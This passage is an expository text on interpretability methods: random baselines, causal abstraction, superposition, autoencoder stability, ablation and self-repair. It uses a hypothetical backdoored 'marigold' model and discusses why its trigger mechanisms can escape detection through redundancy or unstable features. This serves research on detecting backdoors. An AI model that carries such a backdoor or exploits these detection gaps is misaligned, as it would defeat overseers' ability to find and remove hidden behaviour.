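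Researchers can also randomize only part of a network. In a third experiment, the probe used a small model, Pythia-160M, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors with which the model first represents each token, and only the layers above were random. The embeddings already contained some geographical information. The probe still did better on the final layers of the trained model than on those of the random copies, so training had added something there. If the experimenters had randomized the embeddings too, they couldn't have separated the embeddings' contribution from that of the layers above.

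In the marigold example, comparison with the naive model M0 shows whether fine-tuning added the candidate, while comparison with a random network shows whether the method would have found a candidate in any network of that shape. A probe that separates prompts containing "marigold" from prompts without it would probably succeed on the fine-tuned model, on M0 and on a random network, because the word is in the input. A better comparison uses only prompts that contain the word. If the model answers "Rome" on 160 of 200 such prompts and correctly on the other 40, a candidate that is active on the 160 and inactive on the 40 follows the behavior and not just the trigger.

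Beating a random network is "a very low bar", as Méloux and colleagues write. A candidate mechanism that does so has met only the association criterion and still has to be tested by intervention.

### Many circuits for one behavior

Interventions do not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could enumerate candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

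They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons whose values could stand for the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied a group's values from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so they could not determine from this test which algorithm the network used.

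As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had just one circuit with just one reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the effect leveled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

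I think the count of readings overstates the disagreement. For one circuit in an XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings with the cut-off that divides each neuron's activations into 0 and 1. The 24 readings use only six sets of cut-offs. Within each set, the readings assign the same values to every neuron on every input and differ only in the names of the gates. For example, one reading calls a neuron "P or Q" and another calls it "P", where P means that the inputs are not both 1 and Q means that both are 0. P is true whenever Q is, so "P or Q" and "P" have the same value on every input. That still leaves six incompatible readings of one small circuit, which is too many to call any one of them the explanation.

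The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss, though they passed a lenient test. A circuit passed if it could produce the behavior on its own, which is a kind of sufficiency, even if removing it from the full network didn't stop the behavior. Requiring that removal stop the behavior would rule out some circuits, but it could rule out all of them in a network with several complete routes to the same output.

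Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation, though this depends on the purpose. Any of the 85 circuits will do for producing the behavior, but a researcher who wants to remove a backdoor needs to know about all of them.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The match between neurons and algorithms is an instance of *causal abstraction*, a framework that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for interpretability. The researcher writes down an algorithm and claims that the network implements it. For example, given "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", a model should continue with "Anna". One possible algorithm checks whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses the answer from that alone.

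To test the claim, the researcher first specifies a map from the activations to the algorithm's variables. They then take the part of the activations that supposedly stores the order and patch it into a run on a sentence with the other order. The output should switch to the other name. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

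The map is usually linear. It rotates the activations into new coordinates and swaps some of them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output. They also assumed that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

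The proof uses the fact that if every input leaves a distinct set of activations, an unrestricted map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables, and store them in its own coordinates. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm specifies. The network only has to supply a distinct code for each input and a way to reach each output. Because the map can compute the algorithm itself, a successful swap does not show that the network does.

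The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a small reversible network as the map. When the parameters were random, models of every size reached 100% accuracy on the swaps. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most powerful map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps fitted almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

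One response is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the trivial fits, but it assumes that the network stores its features as directions, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Linear maps can also contribute to the result themselves. Sutter and colleagues found cases where the swaps were more accurate than the model itself. Another response is to test the map on new material. The powerful map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data, which suggests that it had memorized the training names.

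Sutter and colleagues advise choosing a map case by case. They say researchers who have no reason to expect linear features must balance the map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers can also fit the same kind of map, with the same amount of training, to a random, untrained network. If it fits equally well, the original fit is no evidence about the trained network. This check doesn't require settling how networks represent information.

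### Three features in two dimensions

Even if features are directions and the researcher has found the right ones, isolation can still fail because the directions may overlap. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. A network can store more than n features in overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. This works tolerably well as long as few of the features are active at the same time.

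The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these unit vectors is −0.5. When only feature 2 is active, with strength 1, the activations are x = d₂. A later layer that reads each feature by taking the dot product of x with that feature's vector gets −0.5 for feature 1, 1 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3. If the layer sets negative values to zero, only feature 2 remains.

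An experimenter now ablates feature 1 by projecting out its direction:

x − (d₁·x)d₁ = (−0.5, 0.87) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.87)

Projecting out d₁ lowers the readout of feature 2 from 1 to 0.75, even though feature 1 was not active, because d₂ has a component along d₁. In general, when only one feature is active and its direction is at angle θ to the direction removed, the projection multiplies its readout by 1 − cos²θ.

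The damage also depends on what else is active. If features 1 and 2 are both active, then x = d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the readout of feature 2 is only 0.5 because feature 1 interferes with it. Projecting out d₁ again leaves (0, 0.87), but this time the readout rises to 0.75. The same ablation weakens an untargeted feature on some prompts and strengthens it on others, and averaging over prompts could hide both effects.

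This can make a feature look necessary when it does not cause the behavior. Suppose the marigold model answers "Rome" only when the readout of feature 2 is above 0.8. Ablating feature 1 then stops the wrong answers on prompts where feature 1 was inactive and did not contribute to them. The necessity share is high, and the experimenter wrongly attributes the answers to feature 1. One control is to ablate another direction that overlaps with feature 2 to the same degree. Here that direction is feature 3, and ablating it stops the answers just as well, which should make the experimenter doubt that feature 1 is the cause.

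Tests that add a feature have the same weakness. Adding d₁ to x = d₂ halves the readout of feature 2, so steering with feature 1 also suppresses feature 2. People who try to recover a planted feature may find a blend of several. Another model may arrange the same features at different angles, so an intervention that had no side effects in the first model may have some in the second.

A two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and projecting out one removes about 0.025% of the other's readout. The loss becomes serious when features lie much closer together than chance, reaching 36% at a cosine of 0.6. An experimenter who has a list of candidate features can compute these cosines before the ablation to see which other features it is likely to affect.

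An experimenter who knows how strongly feature 1 is active, f₁, can remove it more cleanly by subtracting f₁d₁, which is exactly what feature 1 contributed. This leaves d₂ intact when features 1 and 2 are both active, and removes nothing when feature 1 is inactive. The dot product d₁·x does not equal f₁. It was −0.5 when f₁ was 0, and 0.5 when f₁ was 1.

### Do repeated trainings find the same features?

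Sparse autoencoders estimate these strengths, using a list long enough to give each overlapping feature its own entry. The entries help isolate a mechanism only if they reflect the model rather than accidents of the autoencoder's training. One check is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders trained from different random starts shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to break down the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

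Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more detailed and somewhat more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and differing only in their random starts. They counted two features as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. About 52% of features were *stable*, appearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, appearing in at most 5%. This 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30% because the two studies differ in the model, the number of features and the way of counting.

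Removing the stable features also did much more harm than removing the unstable ones, both to the reconstruction of the activations and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable features are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair.

The share of unstable features leveled off at about 8%, even with up to 10 billion tokens of training data. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it accounted for only 83% to 86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design. Choosing the most reproducible features from many runs and briefly retraining them gave a more stable list with nearly the same accuracy, but this required training many autoencoders.

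Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features collapsed. The feature labels, which a language model writes from example texts, could still score well. This is a good reason to report stability alongside labels, since a convincing label doesn't guarantee that the feature reflects anything the model learned.

The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. A backdoor trigger like "marigold" is also a rare surface pattern, so the features that respond to triggers may be among those that autoencoders find least reliably. This is a guess, because the experiments did not include backdoors. A researcher who finds a trigger feature in one autoencoder should look for it in several more before basing a claim on it.

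### Claims about subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs, taken together, occupy nearly the same part of the activation space. Some features fail to reappear, seemingly because the autoencoders represent the same region with different directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, where they knew the true features. Of 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, they forced 20 to lie in a single plane and let the other 80 point anywhere. Autoencoders trained on this data found the 80 almost every time. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane's location was largely consistent across runs. This shows that crowding can cause instability, but they do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

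A researcher could therefore make the claim about the whole *subspace* (a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions) rather than a single direction in it. Projecting out a plane has the same result whichever axes are used to describe it, so a second team that finds the same plane will get the same ablation. A claim about a single direction may not be reproducible in this way.

However, larger subspaces contain more features that aren't involved in the behavior. In the 120-degree example, the only plane is the whole space, so projecting it out removes all three features. In GPT-2, the region containing the unstable features had an effective size of about 60% of the full space, much too large to count as one mechanism. Smaller subspaces that fit one behavior look more promising, but searching for them can produce an illusion, which is discussed with the patching experiments.

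### Components of the weights

Everything so far has looked for mechanisms in activations. *Parameter decomposition* looks in the weights, and defines a mechanism by what an experimenter can ablate. It starts by writing each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

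Writing an adapter as a sum of rank-one matrices does not by itself identify a mechanism, because the same adapter can be written as many such sums, and choosing among them requires a further criterion. The rank-8 adapter BA is a sum of eight rank-one matrices, but for any invertible 8 × 8 matrix R, the product (BR)(R⁻¹A) is the same adapter written as a sum of eight generally different ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues impose four conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should matter on any one input, and each should be simple. The fourth and most important condition is that an experimenter must be able to remove any combination of the components that don't matter on an input without changing the original output.

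*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, already required that removing the unneeded components, fully or partially and in any combination, leave the output unchanged. Suppose a decomposition contains two invented components, Z and −Z, which cancel. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the unneeded components together would accept them. Removing only Z leaves −Z behind and changes the output, so the stricter condition rejects the pair.

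Trying every combination is impossible, since 100 unneeded components can be combined in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. Earlier work sampled combinations at random. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combinations that do the most damage and train the components to withstand them. They report that, in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the resulting components were about as easy to interpret as those from activation-based methods and less prone to split one feature into several narrower ones. They also edited by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotion words, and the edit had the effect they expected.

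Of the candidate units, these components come closest to meeting the isolation criterion, because selective removal is part of their definition. But passing an ablation test on inputs like those in training is weak evidence, because the method selects components that pass such tests. The hand edit is better evidence, because the researchers predicted a change that they had not trained the components to produce. The model is very small by current standards, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that calling the components the network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy examples.

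### Diseases caused by several microbes together

Microbiologists also encounter diseases that no single pure culture can produce. In 1931 Richard Shope, a physician at the Rockefeller Institute, reported that severe swine influenza needed two agents, a bacterium and a virus. Pigs given only the bacterium generally stayed well, those given only the filtered virus became mildly ill, and those given both developed the full disease. An investigator who insisted on a single cause would have ruled out the bacterium and underestimated the virus's role.

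Shope's pigs present the same problem as the marigold model whose trigger detector and "Rome" promoter work only as a pair. The remedy in both cases is to test each part alone, both together and neither, and to report all four results. If only the pair produces the behavior, the pair is the mechanism, and it is a mistake to divide it further.

Superposition is a different problem from joint causation. Shope could learn what each of his two agents did alone because the virus passed through a filter that held back the bacterium. Features in superposition share dimensions, so projecting one out always removes part of the others. A joint cause has to be tested as a larger unit, but with overlapping features a larger unit may only add features that don't contribute to the behavior. To tell which problem they have, experimenters need to measure how the intervention changed the overlapping features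 as well as the behavior.

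## Removing the mechanism, and what redundancy hides

The necessity criterion is harder to apply than it sounds. It requires that the behavior fall when the part is removed, but an experimenter can't take an attention head out of a running model without putting other numbers in its place, and the choice of numbers can determine the result. A behavior that survives the removal is also hard to interpret, because the part may have been irrelevant or another part may have done the same job.

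### Four ways to remove a part

| Method | What replaces the part's output | What the test asks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | What if the part wrote nothing? | Later layers may rely on something the part writes on every input |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a reference set | What if the part wrote only what is typical of that set? | The average may be a value that no input produces |
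| Resample ablation | Its output on another input | What if the part were responding to a different prompt? | The answer depends on which prompt |
| Directional projection | The same output minus its component along one direction | What if nothing extended along this direction? | It also removes part of any overlapping feature |

Suppose a head in the marigold model writes 5 units along some direction on every prompt, and 3 more when the prompt contains "marigold". Later layers have always received at least 5. Zero ablation removes all 8, so it may break those layers in ways unrelated to the trigger. Mean ablation with ordinary landmark questions as the reference set keeps the 5 and removes only the 3. But if every prompt in the reference set contains "marigold", the average is 8 and the ablation removes nothing. A claim based on mean ablation therefore needs a stated reference set.

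Directional projection sets one component to zero, so it shares the weakness of zero ablation. If v·x averages μ over the reference set, the experimenter can instead mean-ablate that single direction by using x − (v·x)v + μv. However, a mean can be abnormal too. A head that writes 5 on half of all prompts and −5 on the other half has a mean output of 0, a value it never writes.

Resample ablation uses only values that the part actually produces, but combines them with activations from a different prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that ablations can put a model into states that no input could produce. The model wasn't trained on such states, so its response to them may reveal little about how it normally works.

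Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place zero, mean and resample ablation on a single scale. They used pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. For a given neuron, a dose λ of 1 is its normal activation, −1 is its activation on the other statement in the pair, and 0 is the midpoint. Write m for the midpoint and Δ for the other statement's activation minus this one's. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives a dose of

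λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, m = 4 and Δ = −4, so zero ablation has a dose of −2. It replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" twice as strong as the one the false statement produces. On the false statement, Δ = 4 and the same ablation has a dose of 2, which doubles the signal already there. To remove only the signal, the experimenter has to set the neuron to 4 in both cases.

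### Controls, and a misleading success

Two controls help separate the loss of a particular mechanism from general damage. One is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads, in similar layers and with outputs of similar magnitude. Suppose ablating the marigold head cuts "Rome" answers from 80% to 20%, while ablating each of 40 comparable heads cuts them by at most 6 points. The marigold head then matters more than an arbitrary head. If several of the 40 ablations each cut the answers by 50 points, the behavior is fragile, and the original result is weak evidence about the marigold head in particular. The other control extends the selectivity check to unrelated tasks such as arithmetic and translation.

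A part can pass both controls and still have a different function from the one the experimenter assigns to it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Engineers know how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check each method's conclusions. In one experiment they disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and tested whether each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling any of the other 385 stopped one or two of the games.

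The result is perfectly reproducible, but the chip has no transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong. Each transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is part of a general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds numbers, which the other two games happened not to need. A transistor can therefore be necessary for Donkey Kong to start without being specific to that game.

Testing more programs would have exposed the mistake, since any other program that needed the same adding circuit would have failed too. The control tasks in an ablation study should therefore include some that closely resemble the behavior. For the marigold head, these might be prompts with other flower names, or questions to which "Rome" is the correct answer. Similarly, many of the 1,565 transistors whose removal made no difference might have mattered in a fourth game.

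### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known ablation study of a language model, found redundancy in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The study examined how the model completes sentences in which one of two names appears twice. For example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. Performance was measured with *logits*, the scores a model computes for every token before it turns them into probabilities. The correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

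Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect the repeated name, others direct attention away from it, and three *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name appeared twice but kept the grammar. They had tried zero ablation and found the results noisy.

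They then ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, the *backup name movers*, had taken over the copying. Before the ablation, four of them had behaved much like name movers, and the rest had done other things, such as copying both names equally. The name movers were doing most of the copying in the intact model, so the 5% drop greatly understates their role.

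A common test of a circuit is *faithfulness*, or how much of the model's performance remains when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. The 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference, falling 0.46 logits short of the full model. A smaller circuit did better, coming within 0.1 logits, even though it left out the backup heads and two heads that push against the correct name. Faithfulness therefore can't show whether a circuit is missing backups.

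Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of *completeness*. If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. Their circuit seemed to pass when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case by building sets one head at a time, they found sets whose removal left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 logits apart, so some other part of the model was evidently still doing the task.

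Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) then disputed the faithfulness score itself in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They tested the same circuit with several reasonable methods and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit exaggerates what the model does. The score changed when they ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads, when they used resample instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated heads at every position in the sentence instead of only those outside the circuit's definition.

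Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.05 and 2, so the first method gives 98%. The percentages for the two sentences are 75% and 1,000%, so the second method gives 538%. In the real data, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Some sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points.

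Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from written programs, so the algorithm was known. In one of them, a connection carried only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and the model fails, so the connection belongs to the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection seems irrelevant. An earlier study had found that three automatic search methods performed imperfectly, but it compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit even though the methods used resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the resample-ablation circuit, all three methods recovered it exactly.

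They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For the indirect-object sentences, zero ablation tests what makes the model produce a name at all, whereas mean ablation tests what makes it pick the right name once it is going to produce one. Both are sensible things to test, so the disagreement between their scores need not be alarming, but it becomes a problem if researchers choose the method after seeing the scores.

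### How much of the damage the model repairs

The backup heads are an example of *self-repair*, in which later components partly make up for an ablation within the same run. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and recorded how much each later layer then contributed to the logit of the original answer, across 1,209 factual prompts. For ablations in the middle layers, changes in the later layers' contributions restored about 70% of what the ablation removed.

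Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards the ability to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, and say this disproves the explanation. Their finding shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still have encouraged it in GPT-2.

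Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely. For the same head, later components restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the ablation had removed on others.

Part of the apparent repair is only arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains gets larger. If L is the original logit and E the amount that the head added to it directly, the change in the logit is

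(S/S′ − 1)L − (S/S′)E

Suppose that the logit L is 10, the head's direct effect E is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component's output has changed. At S/S′ = 1.06 the logit rises by 0.07, so removing a helpful head appears to improve the model. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. For one head, they found that the scaling number shrank on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most under resample ablation, and on all of them under zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling number fixed.

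Another part of the repair comes from components that normally counteract the ablated head. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If the experimenter ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting, and the logit falls by only 0.3. That fall matches the head's net effect in the intact model. If instead an idle backup head starts adding 0.7 after the ablation, the logit also falls by 0.3, but this understates the ablated head's effect in the intact model, which was the full 1. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter can record what the later component contributed before the ablation, which was −0.7 for the opposing neuron and zero for the backup head.

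Ahmad and colleagues argue that opposition of this kind explains self-repair in general. They varied the dose on the one or two neurons that mattered most to a model's judgment of whether a statement was true, and measured how 81 later directions responded. The contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of these moved against the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. This is good evidence against self-repair by components that switch on only when something fails. But a backup head whose contribution grows in proportion to the loss would also produce a straight line, even if it opposed nothing in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the 52 may not be typical.

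In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the ten most important copying heads in GPT-2 XL on the indirect-object task. The other components and the rescaling restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 logits came from heads that normally suppress the answer but now did so less, 0.51 from changes in all the remaining components, and the rest from the rescaling.

They then compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits and so finished slightly better than it started. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12. The small model restored more partly because its suppressing heads had been subtracting about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so there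 was more suppression to relax. The OPT family of models showed the same trend. If the trend holds for other tasks, single ablations understate a component's role most in small models, the ones researchers can study most thoroughly.

Gupta and Ahmad and their colleagues published in 2026, but the models they studied date from 2019 to 2024 and have at most about 12 billion parameters. No one seems to have published measurements of self-repair in the much larger models that companies released in 2025 and 2026, so extending the Pythia trend to them would be rash.

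### Silencing and lesions in songbirds

Self-repair makes a part look less important than it is, but an ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance, as Otchy and colleagues (2015) found in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. Temporarily silencing Nif, a region in the brains of zebra finches, badly disrupted the birds' courtship songs, which suggested that Nif helps to produce them. But birds whose Nif the researchers had permanently destroyed were singing normally again within days.

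The explanation is that Nif sends input to HVC, another region, which controls the song, and suddenly losing this input disrupted HVC. Over the following days, HVC's activity returned to normal without Nif, and so did the song. Otchy and colleagues found the same conflict in rats, where temporarily silencing the motor cortex severely impaired a learned movement that survived permanent damage to the same area.

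Ablating part of a running model resembles temporary silencing, because the weights stay fixed and later layers cannot adjust. A necessity share near 1 could mean that the ablated head supplies the content of the behavior, or that losing the head disrupts a later component that does. Mean ablation reduces the risk of such disruption, since later layers still receive their usual average input.

To match the permanent lesion more closely, an experimenter could ablate the head permanently and then briefly train the model on general text that contains no examples of the behavior. If the marigold model starts answering "Rome" again, the head was probably supporting the behavior without producing it. The experimenter should also give the naive model the same training, to check that the text doesn't teach the behavior by itself.

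### Two parts, joined by OR or AND

Suppose two parts, A and B, can cause a behavior. In the OR case either part is enough, and in the AND case both are necessary. An experimenter can remove parts from the intact model, or remove both and then restore one.

| Intervention | OR case | AND case |
|---|---|---|
| None | Behavior present | Behavior present |
| Remove A only | Present | Absent |
| Remove B only | Present | Absent |
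| Remove both | Absent | Absent |
| Remove both, then restore A | Present | Absent |
| Remove both, then restore B | Present | Absent |

When either part alone can produce the behavior (the OR case), removing one part at a time misses both causes because the behavior never changes. Restoring one part at a time misses them in the AND case, where both parts are needed, because the behavior never returns. Removing both parts stops the behavior in either case, which shows that the pair matters but not whether one part is enough or both are needed.

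With only two parts, A and B, removing B from the intact model and restoring A to a model that lacks both produce the same state, with A present and B absent. The two tests differ only in their baseline. An ablation study compares that state with the intact model to find what was lost, and a restoration study compares it with the model that lacks both parts to find what returned. With more than two parts, the two tests produce different states, so the experimenter has to run each one separately.

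The OR case also covers two arrangements that look the same in the table. Both parts may normally be active, or B may be a backup that is idle until A fails. The experimenter can tell which arrangement is present by removing A while holding B at its normal output. The behavior survives if B was already active, but disappears if B was idle, because holding B at its idle output prevents it from taking over.

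Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extend this reasoning to automatic circuit searches. They prove that searches which remove connections can find every AND cause but not every OR cause, while searches which restore connections can miss AND causes. Most published methods only remove connections, but they propose running both searches. They label a connection AND if only the removal search finds it, OR if only the restoration search finds it, and additive if both do, meaning that its effect adds to those of other connections.

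On the indirect-object task, connections labeled OR came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while connections labeled AND typically came from heads with different functions. This is what we would expect if OR connections are spare copies and AND connections are separate steps. In a check of the labels on GPT-2 small, removing one OR connection changed little, and removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. The check on the OR connections was partly circular, because they were labeled OR for having been missed by the removal search.

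### From single parts to sets

The proofs assume that each gate connects directly to the output, and the method can fail when it doesn't. Suppose the marigold model has two routes to "Rome", each with its own trigger detector and a promoter that depends on it. Call the parts D1 and P1 on one route, and D2 and P2 on the other. The behavior appears if

(D1 and P1) or (D2 and P2)

Removing any one part leaves the other route working, and restoring any one part to a model that lacks all four leaves both routes broken. Neither single ablation nor single restoration therefore detects any of the four causes.

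Many search methods are *greedy*, meaning they test parts in order and carry each decision forward. Suppose the order is D1, P1, D2, P2. The removal search takes out D1 and then P1 without any effect, so it discards them. Removing either D2 or P2 then stops the behavior, so the search records both. The restoration search begins with all four missing. Restoring D1 has no effect, so the search leaves it in place and doesn't record it. Restoring P1 completes the route and produces the behavior, so the search records P1 and takes it out again. The same happens with D2 and P2, so the search records P2 but not D2. Neither search records D1. Chen and colleagues' rule would label D2 as AND, P1 as OR and P2 as additive, although all four parts have the same logical relation to the behavior.

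J. L. Mackie described that relation in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), using the example of a short circuit that causes a house fire. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because a fire can start in other ways, and it wasn't sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby. But it was a needed part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient. Mackie called it an *INUS condition*, an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of a condition that is itself **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient. D1 is an INUS condition because it does nothing alone, the set {D1, P1} is enough to produce the behavior, the set fails without D1, and the model can do without the set because it has another route.

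The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a similar idea in *Causes* (1976). He pictured each sufficient cause of a disease as a pie whose slices are *component causes*. The disease occurs when any one pie is complete, and a component is necessary only if it appears in every pie. Every pie for cholera includes the cholera bacterium, but also a susceptible host, which is why Pettenkofer could drink the culture and suffer little harm. The marigold model has two pies with no component in common, so none of its four components is necessary.

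The necessity criterion can therefore apply to a set of parts. In the example, an experimenter must remove at least one part from each route to stop the behavior, and four pairs do this: {D1, D2}, {D1, P2}, {P1, D2} and {P1, P2}. To test a single part, the experimenter disables the other route first. With D2 removed, ablating either D1 or P1 stops the behavior.

Wang and colleagues used nearly the same test, though they didn't describe it in Mackie's terms. For every head in their circuit, they required some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. All 26 heads passed, but for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference. An effect this small is weak support, because a model that has already lost many parts may be close to failing, and then almost anything could matter. The random-component control therefore needs to be repeated in the damaged model.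 If random heads matter just as much there, the result is no reason to include the head in the mechanism.

### How many sets there are

Testing every set of parts is difficult because a model with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million, and testing them all at one second each would take more than two years. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing only the 10,296 pairs of those heads is feasible, but it would not have revealed the full extent of the name movers' backups, since eight heads took over from three name movers.

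Clever algorithms can avoid trying every subset, but the search can still take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many versions of the search problem are intractable for simple feed-forward networks, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless some widely held conjectures in computer science are false. Several versions remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. These results concern the worst case, so trained networks may be easier to search. But nobody has shown that they are, and a search that finds no backup in a trained network doesn't prove that there isn't one.

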